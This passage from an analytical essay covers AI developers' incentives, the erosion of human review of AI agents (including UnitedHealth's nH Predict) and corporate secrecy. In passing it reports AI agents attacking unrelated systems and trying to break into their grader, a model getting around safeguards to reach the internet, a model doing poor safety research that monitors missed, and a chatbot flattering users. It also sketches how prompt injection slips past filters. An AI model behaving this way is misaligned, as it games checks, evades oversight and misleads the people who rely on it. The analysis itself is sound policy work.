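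Developers loosened some commitments in 2025 and early 2026, when the danger was mostly hypothetical, and tightened their practices after one of them had a frightening accident. These changes don't show a steady decline, which is better than the model predicts, but safety improved in response to an accident that happened to do little damage.

### The call to slow down

In that accident, known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. They also tried to break into the grader that scored their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

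Amodei treated it as a warning to the whole industry. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers, though he offered no calculation for this forecast. His other reason was that AI had begun to do a large part of the work of building its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that progress had sped up drastically since the summer.

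He proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The White House later backed similar evaluators in a voluntary agreement with the industry.

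The order of these steps fits the two-firm game. Letting evaluators in requires little sacrifice from a company and allows its rivals to check its conduct, which they need to do before any agreement on pace can last. Slowing down requires a larger sacrifice, and Amodei asks everyone to make it at the same time.

More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). They said many employees at both companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models were difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

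The report shows that the disagreement reaches well beyond a few people who have resigned. It doesn't establish how common such views are, because its sources are anonymous and people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a journalist than people who aren't.

One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models for internal use. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it wouldn't stop developers from competing. A company could still use an unreleased model to design the next one, and outsiders would know less about the unreleased model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

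### Anthropic's flotation and its delay

The dispute sharpened as Anthropic prepared to go public. On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." They accuse the company of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff as it weakened its pledges.

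*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week. They include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the theorems on incomplete proxies, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. People with such different aims are unlikely to agree on what a safe company would do, but they all object to the gap between Anthropic's warnings and its conduct. The statement singles out Anthropic because of the company's claims about itself, and does not argue that its models are more dangerous than its rivals'.

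The flotation raised about $81 billion. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. The company would use the time to make its models harder to steal and to improve their alignment, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

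*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its own most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic said no incident had prompted its own delay. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

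Both delays show that a leading developer can slow down without a law or an agreement, but not that it can do so for long. A company can keep its place through a six-week delay even if its rivals continue at full speed.

Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. In another experiment, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the period he wants for everyone. A company that believed its own warnings but feared its competitors would probably do this, and so would one that wanted credit for caution while giving up little. The figures alone aren't enough to tell which motive explains the shorter wait.

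Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day despite the delay, ABC News reports. If investors generally rewarded caution, Amodei's race to the top would have a stronger basis than recruits' preferences. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and Nolan notes that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had spread over the weekend. Investors may have been excited by the technology and indifferent to the delay.

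### Whether the warnings serve the companies

AI developers may be sincere when they warn about AI, but the warnings may also serve their commercial interests if a slowdown would spare them an expensive race. The writer Cory Doctorow argues that they have this commercial motive in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (Doctorow, 2026). Customers can easily switch chatbots, so a company that spends billions on a better model loses its advantage when a rival releases the next one. The firms could escape this race by agreeing not to compete, but antitrust law forbids that, and Chinese models that customers can run themselves are only about four months behind. Doctorow thinks talk of superintelligence could persuade governments to permit such an agreement and keep the Chinese models out.

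Scott Alexander replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) that many people with nothing to gain share the companies' fears. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or similar permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher. Some employees have given up large amounts of equity to leave and warn about the risks. Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry, and by 2017 he was publicly worrying that companies would neglect safety in an arms race. Alexander also argues that inventing the danger would be a very stupid way to try to make money.

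This is strong evidence against the idea that companies made up the danger. The dates are especially convincing because Amodei had no AI company to protect in 2013. The survey is somewhat weaker evidence, because researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer it and because it records opinions about a risk that nobody can yet measure.

But Doctorow's argument about incentives can hold even if every executive is sincere, because someone can honestly fear a technology and still prefer the remedy that suits their company. Amodei acknowledges in his plan that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, which is roughly what Doctorow expected the industry to ask for. In the two-firm game, an agreement to test fully would improve safety and raise each firm's payoff from 30 to 50. Firms that profit from such an agreement may therefore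 be acting in good faith, but its terms could still be unfair to customers or newcomers even if it improves safety.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting its participants manage it. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader most.

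The effect of an agreement therefore depends largely on what it restricts and who checks compliance. If developers agreed to a minimum testing period, confirmed by independent evaluators, they could still compete on price and quality, and a new company could join on the same terms. An agreement that barred new companies from training powerful models would protect the profits of companies already doing so, even if it made nobody safer.

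## Why businesses remove human checks

The bank, hospital or shop that buys an AI agent decides how closely to supervise it, however carefully the developer tested the model. Supervision costs money and slows work, so a business may drop a check if most of the damage it prevents would fall on other people, even when that damage is far greater than the cost of the check.

### When review pays for itself

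Suppose a company uses an agent to process payments. The agent makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 actions and each mistake costs $10,000, so the average loss is $10 per action. A human reviewer costs $2 per action and catches 90% of the mistakes, which prevents $9 of loss per action.

| Per action | Firm bears the whole loss | Firm bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that review saves the firm | $9.00 | $0.90 |
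| Cost of review | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Firm's net gain from review | $7.00 | −$1.10 |

In the second case the firm drops the review. Over a million actions it gains $1.1 million, and customers and strangers lose $8.1 million. In general, review pays for the firm when

*s* × *p* × *L* × *q* > *c*,

where *s* is the firm's share of the loss, *p* the chance of a mistake, *L* its cost, *q* the proportion of mistakes the reviewer catches and *c* the cost of review. With these numbers, the firm keeps the reviewer only if it bears more than about 22% of the loss. Refunds, lawsuits and lost customers all raise that share.

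Delay adds to *c* by an amount that depends on competitors. If every firm reviews its agents' work, customers can't get faster service elsewhere, and an hour's wait might cost $1 per action in lost business. Review then costs $3 in total and is still worthwhile for a firm that bears the whole loss. If rivals let their agents act at once, the same wait might cost $8. Review then costs $10 to prevent $9 of loss, so even this firm stops reviewing, and the firms that still review lose more business.

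Dropping a check can also be the right decision. If a better agent errs only once in 10,000 actions, the $2 review prevents an average of $0.90 of loss, and the money would do more good elsewhere. But to make that decision well, the firm has to know how bad the worst mistake could be. A mistake that happens once in ten million actions and costs $100 million adds $10 to the average loss per action, yet a firm could use the agent for years without seeing one. A company with $5 million in assets would also bear at most a twentieth of that loss, because it can't pay more than it has.

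### Reviewers who approve almost everything

A firm can keep its reviewers even when they no longer catch enough mistakes to be an effective check. In the example, a reviewer who catches fewer than 20% of mistakes isn't worth $2, even to a firm that bears the whole loss. The firm might still keep that reviewer to satisfy a regulator or to have someone to blame.

Habit is one reason businesses remove human checks. Somebody who has approved 999 harmless actions in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be different. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. A careful user would also approve nearly everything from an agent that rarely errs, so this figure doesn't prove that users are careless. A company could test for carelessness by planting harmful requests among the ordinary ones and counting how many people approve them.

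Reviewers may also lack time. An employee with a thousand cases to check in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each. In January 2019 the American health company CVS expected requests for advance approval of treatment to rise by 16% that year in its Medicare division. It planned to cut the clinical team that reviewed them from 242 people to 220, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). That would have meant about 28% more requests per reviewer, though CVS expected software to take over some of the work.

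The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group of people reads through millions of ChatGPT users' messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 840,000 people at ChatGPT's present size. If each reviewer could read 100 conversations a day, OpenAI would need nearly 1,700 reviewers to read one conversation a week from each of those users. Software can narrow the search, but then people see only the cases it selects.

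The third cause, a penalty for disagreeing, is harder for outsiders to spot because a qualified person still makes the decision. The best-documented example comes from American health insurance.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealthcare is one of the three largest insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the public health programme for Americans aged 65 and over. The government pays it a set amount for each member, so it keeps more if it spends less on care. In 2022 an average stay in a skilled nursing facility, where many patients recover after leaving hospital, cost the public programme about $14,650, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of care at home.

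Since 2019 naviHealth has managed this kind of care for UnitedHealthcare, whose parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, uses the records of similar past patients to estimate how long someone will stay in a nursing facility, how much they will recover and what help they will need afterwards.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of how staff use these estimates. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, use them to plan for patients' discharge and to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies for care. Coordinators can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians. Only these physicians can issue denials, and the company says they don't rely on nH Predict to do so.

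Reporters at the health news site STAT found that this freedom to disagree was much narrower in practice. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), naviHealth told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected, and later within 1%. When employees argued that a patient needed a longer stay, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. Staff who did not comply could lose their jobs, according to STAT's summary in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*.

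The reported 1% target leaves coordinators little room to depart from the algorithm's projections. A 2019 nH Predict report obtained by the Senate subcommittee projected a stay of 16.6 days. Suppose a coordinator has 100 patients with that projection, or 1,660 projected days in total. If the target applies to the total, the coordinator can exceed those 1,660 days by less than 17, so one patient who needs twice the projected time uses up the allowance for all 100. An estimate can be right on average and still be badly wrong for many individuals, and the coordinators' job is to notice those individuals. Under the reported target, the algorithm could determine most stays without issuing a denial.

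The patient's lawyer said naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day. That match with the algorithm's estimate doesn't prove that the algorithm made the decision, since the company uses the estimates to help schedule reviews and a denial can only follow a review. But scheduling a review earlier can still cause a patient to lose coverage earlier.

### What the denial figures can and can't show

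The Senate subcommittee's majority staff obtained figures from UnitedHealthcare on requests for admission to three kinds of facility. The last column shows each denial rate multiplied by the number of requests.

| Type of facility | Denied in 2019 | Denied in 2022 | Additional denials a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | 1.4% | 12.6% | about 31,000 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 71.4% | about 18,000 |
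| Long-term acute care hospital | 53.7% | 83.7% | about 3,000 |
| All three | 8.7% | 22.7% | about 52,000 |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6% over the same period, so the increase was concentrated in this expensive area. The nH Predict algorithm, which critics often link to the increase, can't explain all of it. About 40% of the additional denials were for rehabilitation facilities and acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use the software. The figures also count refused admissions, while the reported 1% target was for how long patients stayed once admitted. The subcommittee left open whether software or people had caused the rise.

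It did find that UnitedHealthcare knew automation could increase denials. In early 2021, the company tested a different model that helped sort requests into those it could approve automatically and those a person had to review. Reviews became faster and denials rose. In its minutes, the company attributed the extra denials to evidence the original reviewers had missed. This may be true, but denials would also rise if the software were better at finding reasons to refuse than reasons to approve.

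*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), reports that 19 insurers together denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, two senators wrote in a letter to the company (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, July 2026).

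Out of every 1,000 denials, then, patients appealed 180 and won 171, and nobody reviewed the other 820 on appeal. People probably appeal the strongest cases, so the 95% success rate can't be assumed to apply to the rest. Still, about 17% of all denials were overturned. The AHA, which represents American hospitals, notes that naviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors.

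These figures are better evidence about human review than about nH Predict, because UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission decisions a year earlier, in May 2023. Insurers maintain that a person makes every final denial, but those people refused care that the insurers approved once somebody complained.

Businesses remove human checks partly because mistakes can cost them little or even save them money. The firm in the payments example bears only a tenth of the cost of a mistake, and an insurer can profit from a wrongful denial because it avoids paying for the care. CVS estimated in 2022 that automatically approving hospital and other inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, while its denials of such claims had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs. When a reviewer stops a wrongful denial, the insurer pays for the nursing stay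 as well as the reviewer's salary.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In November 2023 the families of several patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that it had used nH Predict in place of doctors. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

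The 90% error rate that news stories often attribute to the algorithm is, as Potter explains, the plaintiffs' figure for the share of appealed denials that the company reversed, so it has the same weakness as the inspector general's 95%. The plaintiffs also say that fewer than one in 500 patients appealed, a figure Cofone repeats in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*. The inspector general found a far higher rate of appeal for refused admissions, so the plaintiffs' figure doesn't apply to every kind of denial.

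In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims depend on whether UnitedHealthcare broke a promise in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court will therefore have to consider whether a doctor who signs a denial has actually made the decision.

On 9 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs much of the evidence they would need, including documents on nH Predict's design goals and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth, and how UnitedHealth's AI Review Board oversaw the tool. UnitedHealth doesn't have to hand over the source code, the data or the rules behind the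 predictions.

The order also covers records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about care. These records could matter more than the source code, because they should show whether an employee could disagree with the algorithm without being penalized.

The order settled only what the company must disclose. The court called the question of whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions "a merits-based argument that the parties can address later". InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the court later gave the company until 29 April to produce the documents. In September the two sides were still preparing for a decision on whether the case could proceed on behalf of all affected members. The rise in denials is a finding from the company's own data, the 1% target is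 STAT's reporting, and the claim that an algorithm replaced doctors remains an allegation.

### How people supervise coding agents

Users of coding agents also hand over more control over time, though most have no manager telling them to agree with the software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

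Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic infers that, with experience, people stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. This is a reasonable reading, and it suggests that they are still paying attention. But the study compared people with different amounts of experience, so the difference may partly reflect cautious users giving up on the product before they reached 750 sessions. Interrupting also works only if the user is watching and can still undo the damage.

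The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns were getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Few people will watch a screen for that long, and the agent is meant to make watching unnecessary.

Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement appeared in 67% of actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff check the results later, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

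AI agents used by Anthropic's own staff doubled their success rate on the hardest tasks between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It is healthy for people to trust an agent more because it has improved, but it becomes a problem when they extend that trust to tasks on which nobody has tested the agent.

Defaults have started to change in response. Anthropic has introduced an "auto mode", in which software rather than the user decides which actions to block. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but says it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Unlike an accidental mistake, an attacker can adapt, trying different wordings until one gets past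 the filter.

Cheap automatic checks could still preserve some of the reviews that firms would otherwise drop. Suppose such a check costs one cent per action and stops 89% of the payment agent's mistakes. Even a firm that bears only a tenth of the loss would save $0.89, so it would keep the check. But the checker may miss subtler faults, as OpenAI's monitors did with GPT-6 Astra's poor safety research.

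### Agents with access to personal accounts

Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, but a purchase or an email is harder to undo. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative through any account the user connects. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, after launching them in September on more expensive plans. Meta offers a competing agent, Muse, and Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half.

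With this kind of permission, a user who connects an email account makes one decision that may cover thousands of later messages. The user bears most of the loss from a bad purchase, and the recipient may bear the loss from a misleading email. The developer has a reason to ask for approval rarely, but it could reduce this conflict of interest by asking only about actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. Anthropic estimates that these are a small share of what agents do, though the share is probably higher for agents that shop and write letters than for those that edit code.

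### When customers reward control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that businesses have good reasons to keep AI under control, because firms whose systems make too many mistakes will lose money and customers to firms that supervise theirs better. They also argue that control doesn't require a person to approve every action. A firm can limit what an agent may access, monitor its work, audit samples of that work and build in ways to stop the agent.

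This argument is often right. A company whose agent deletes its own database bears nearly all of the loss, so *s* in the formula for review is close to 1, and it learns about the loss within minutes. It will then restrict the agent's permissions or find another supplier without a regulator telling it to. The argument also fits the behaviour of experienced Claude Code users, who gave up routine approvals but intervened more often.

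The argument depends on the person who suffers from a mistake being able to notice it, trace it to the system and switch to another company. Medicare Advantage patients are badly placed to do any of this. They choose an insurer before they know what care they will need, they may not know that software influenced a decision, and they are recovering from an illness or injury when the denial arrives. Hospitals provided some correction. In a survey cited by the Senate subcommittee, 19% of hospital systems had stopped accepting at least one Medicare Advantage plan in 2023, but this also leaves patients with fewer hospitals to choose from.

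Firms also have to learn from their mistakes before they become too large to survive. A retailer can try an agent on small refunds, count the errors and tighten its checks, but a power grid operator may not get a second attempt. Even the retailer needs staff who can recognize a correct refund, and it may have let them go when it stopped reviewing refunds.

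## How secrecy delays correction

People harmed by a badly chosen incentive can usually describe the harm, but they often can't trace it to its cause. Until they learn how the company made its decisions, they can't say which one it should change. In April 2025, ChatGPT users could notice that it had begun to flatter them, but only OpenAI knew about the new reward for thumbs-ups, the favourable user tests and the testers' doubts.

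### The decisions outsiders can't see

The public has learned about decisions like these mostly from leaks and unnamed employees, sometimes years later.

| Kind of decision | Example | How the public learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training target | GPT-4o's reward for thumbs-ups | OpenAI's own explanation | About a week |
| Weights on competing goals | Facebook's five points for an angry reaction | Leaked documents | About four years |
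| A/B results | More frequent return visits with the HH version of GPT-4o | Unnamed employees | About seven months |
| Launch criteria | Facebook's refusal of corrections that cost too much engagement | Leaked documents | Over a year |
| Internal objections | Testers' doubts about HH | OpenAI in part, then unnamed employees | One week to seven months |

The staff who design a training run know its target, but customers don't, even if they build products on the model, and outside testers have to infer it from the model's behaviour. Those testers could have shown that GPT-4o flattered people more after the update, but not whether the new reward, the fresher data or the memory feature caused this.

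Fewer people know the weights, usually the engineers who set them and the managers who approve changes. The weights matter because a signal can do far more damage at a high weight than at a low one, as with the assistants Meta trained on heart reactions. A company that disclosed the signal but not its weight would leave out the more important fact.

Product teams and executives see the A/B results. Nobody else can reproduce them, because outsiders can't randomly assign ChatGPT's users to two versions of the model. Executives also know the launch criteria, which they may never have written down. Directors and investors depend largely on what managers tell them. Internal objections may reach only the people in one meeting or Slack channel. If testers don't formally record their doubts, even a regulator who can demand documents may miss them.

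### Difficulty and choice

OpenAI doesn't know exactly why GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research, so it couldn't publish a full explanation even if it wanted to. But it can look up how much weight a reward had or which version brought more users back. A company that doesn't publish numbers like these is choosing to withhold them.

The best evidence on how companies make this choice is a yearly survey of what AI developers disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions, of which 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use afterwards. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time,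 and the companies could dispute the results.

Companies scored an average of 41 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The fall since 2024 probably exaggerates the decline in transparency, because the criteria changed in 2025, as Stanford's AI institute, HAI, points out. Only nine questions stayed the same, and several became stricter. Half as many companies submitted reports as in 2024, when those reports had revealed much new information. Individual answers are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

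Companies scored worst on the properties of their training data (15%), followed by usage data (25%), computing power (26%) and the model's impact after release (29%). None published detailed usage statistics for its main model, which makes it hard to estimate how many people a harmful change affects. Only about half described their training stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions.

On the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM answered every question about the resources behind its model, and Midjourney and Mistral answered none. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends largely on each company's priorities. IBM may have less to protect, since it spent only about $10 million on its model, but its score shows that a commercial developer can answer these questions and stay in business.

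What the companies disclose also fits their incentives. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Good capability results attract customers, while publishing a risk may help someone sue the company. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that also serve consumers, perhaps because business customers ask for such information and can use it.

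A company could get a perfect score on the index without disclosing most of the decisions in the table. It would have to disclose its training objectives, but not their weights. It would have to state what level of risk would stop a release, as seven companies did, but not how much a rise in usage counts in a model's favour. It would not have to disclose A/B results or staff objections.

Meta scored below average on the index, yet its researchers have published two of the most revealing accounts of training for engagement. Between them, the papers on its AI characters and on its assistants trained on heart reactions gave live test results and reward weights, so readers could catch a claim that Meta's own figures contradicted. Unfortunately, publishing exposes a company to criticism that a rival with worse practices and no papers escapes, so Meta's lawyers have a good argument against releasing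 another paper.

### Access that companies can withdraw

Researchers can study a product without seeing internal documents if they can collect enough data on what it shows people. Social media companies gave researchers access to such data for a while, then withdrew much of that access.

Luca Belli co-founded Twitter's team for machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability in 2017. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) recalls that platforms were then opening internal data to outsiders because they had realised that their products might harm society. No American law required this access, so the platforms could end it at any time. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. In 2023 Twitter ended free academic access to its API, the interface through which outside software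 can collect posts in bulk, and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring Facebook and Instagram.

Without this data, it is also harder to tell whether a correction has worked. In August 2026 Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work.

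Companies sometimes offer to run outsiders' tests for them. In one such arrangement, the researchers state the hypotheses and the platform tests them. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) calls this "independence by permission" and warns that industry research often produces results that suit the industry.

The European Union legally requires the largest services to give researchers access to data. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act (DSA), qualifying researchers can get public data and can apply to a national regulator for non-public data, the European Commission (2025) explains. The second route opened on 29 October 2025, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Delegated act on data access enters into force* (2025). The regulator vets applicants, who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, keep the data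 secure, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results. The European Commission limits requests to data needed to study systemic risks in the EU. The preamble to these rules gives the results of A/B tests as an example of what researchers may request, so the law could open up some of the evidence that companies guard most closely.

The DSA never defines "data", so how much it will open up is uncertain. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms exploit this gap by narrowing the term to aggregated, anonymised datasets they defined in advance. Aggregated data can hide important harms, such as a chatbot manipulating a few susceptible users.

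Enforcement is also slow. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to meet its transparency and researcher access duties and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026). Researchers may therefore have to wait until January 2027, more than three years after X ended free access.

In August 2026, the EU extended these duties to ChatGPT by designating it a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, finds the label odd but notes that the DSA has no category for very large AI services. Access matters even more for chatbots, because outsiders can collect public posts from a feed, but only the user and the company can see a conversation. Belli notes that an outside auditor may have to ask users to donate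 their conversations. Allan Brooks's million-word transcript shows how much one donation can reveal, but people who volunteer may differ from those a chatbot harms most.

### Employees who raise concerns

Staff are often the first to see a problem, but their employer has considerable control over what they may say and to whom. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three replied a week later in an open letter to the company's safety committees, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

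OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denies firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. They deny mishandling information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports Korbak's statement that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

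Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has the investigation's findings and hasn't said specifically what the researchers did. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that was too strict for an outside evaluation to work. The letter also warns that the dismissals have made colleagues afraid to disagree openly. That is plausible whichever account is right, since employees who don't know which message broke the rule have a reason to send fewer messages. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the rule without the information it was meant to protect.

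Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar complaint to Fortune (2024) two years earlier. He described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it, and inform officers and directors of reports at least quarterly.

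These protections are better suited to reporting an emergency than a harmful metric. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who objects that a chatbot flatters lonely users would probably not be protected, because the harm is spread over many separate conversations. The law also covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, and it doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among those they may tell. Other employment laws may help in such cases, but an employee would need a lawyer to determine whether they apply.

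### The unpublished American testing framework

Governments can add to the secrecy. The White House says that on 1 August 2026 it finalised a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but it has not published the text. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies, and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

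On 30 October the government said it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes them as the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft executive order and 28 messages to AI companies about "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release. The government's grounds included national security, confidential business information and the privacy of internal deliberations. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on them.

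Secrecy is easier to justify for the messages than for the framework, since the government says the messages draw on companies' private customer lists. The framework might reveal which kinds of attack officials fear most, but they could black out those passages and publish the rest. The government says it can't separate out any part for release.

Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public doesn't know which models the framework covers. It also can't tell whether reviewers consider manipulation and dependence or only threats such as hacking. If officials hold back a model, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the model was dangerous or its developer was out of favour. Allen worries about the second possibility, arguing that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before.

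### What confidentiality protects

Some secrecy is justified. Training methods are expensive to develop and easy for a rival to copy. Chatbot logs contain medical details and other things people have told nobody else, so publishing them would hurt the users researchers want to protect. Details of safeguards can help attackers, though this justifies less secrecy than companies sometimes suggest. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 developers described how they prevent theft of their models, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason to withhold other information.

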